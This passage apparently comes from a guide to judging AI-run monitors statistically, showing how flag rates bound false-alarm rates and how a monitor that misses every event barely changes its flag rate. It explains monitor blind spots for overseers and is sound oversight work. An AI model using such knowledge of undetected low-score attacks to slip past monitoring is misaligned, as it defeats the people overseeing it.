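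Planted attacks can support such an assumption. If 27 of the 30 attacks that the detector missed in the invented test had scores in the upper band, 80% would be a plausible figure for similar attacks. The test would provide little evidence about a new kind of attack to which the detector gives very low scores. The assumption is also doubtful for detectors that reason before they answer, because reasoning tends to push scores to the extremes even when the verdict is wrong. Reviewers can use a second detector built differently, or complaints from users, to find runs worth checking among those the first detector scored low.

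### Flag rates on real traffic

Operators often know only their *flag rate*, the share of all real runs that set off an alarm. Some reports present it as a false-alarm rate, but it includes the events that the detector caught. The equation for the judge's marks applies here too. With flag rate *R*, detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*,

*R* = *b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × *F*

If the detector does no worse than guessing, meaning it flags events at least as often as it flags harmless runs, the false-alarm rate *F* can't be higher than the flag rate *R*. Since *D* is at most 1, *F* is at least (*R* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). The two rates are close only when events are much rarer than alarms.

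In the million runs, *R* is 0.108%. An operator who is sure that at most 1 run in 10,000 contains an event can conclude that the false-alarm rate is between 0.098% and 0.108%. If the base rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000, the range is 0.008% to 0.108%. After reviewing the alarms, the operator can calculate the false-alarm rate directly by subtracting the 85 confirmed events and dividing the remaining 1,000 alarms by the number of harmless runs. The result is almost the same whether the detector missed 15 events or 600.

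None of this limits the detection rate. If an update made the detector miss every event while its false alarms stayed the same, the flag rate would fall only from 0.108% to 0.100%, and an operator watching that figure might mistake the drop for an improvement.
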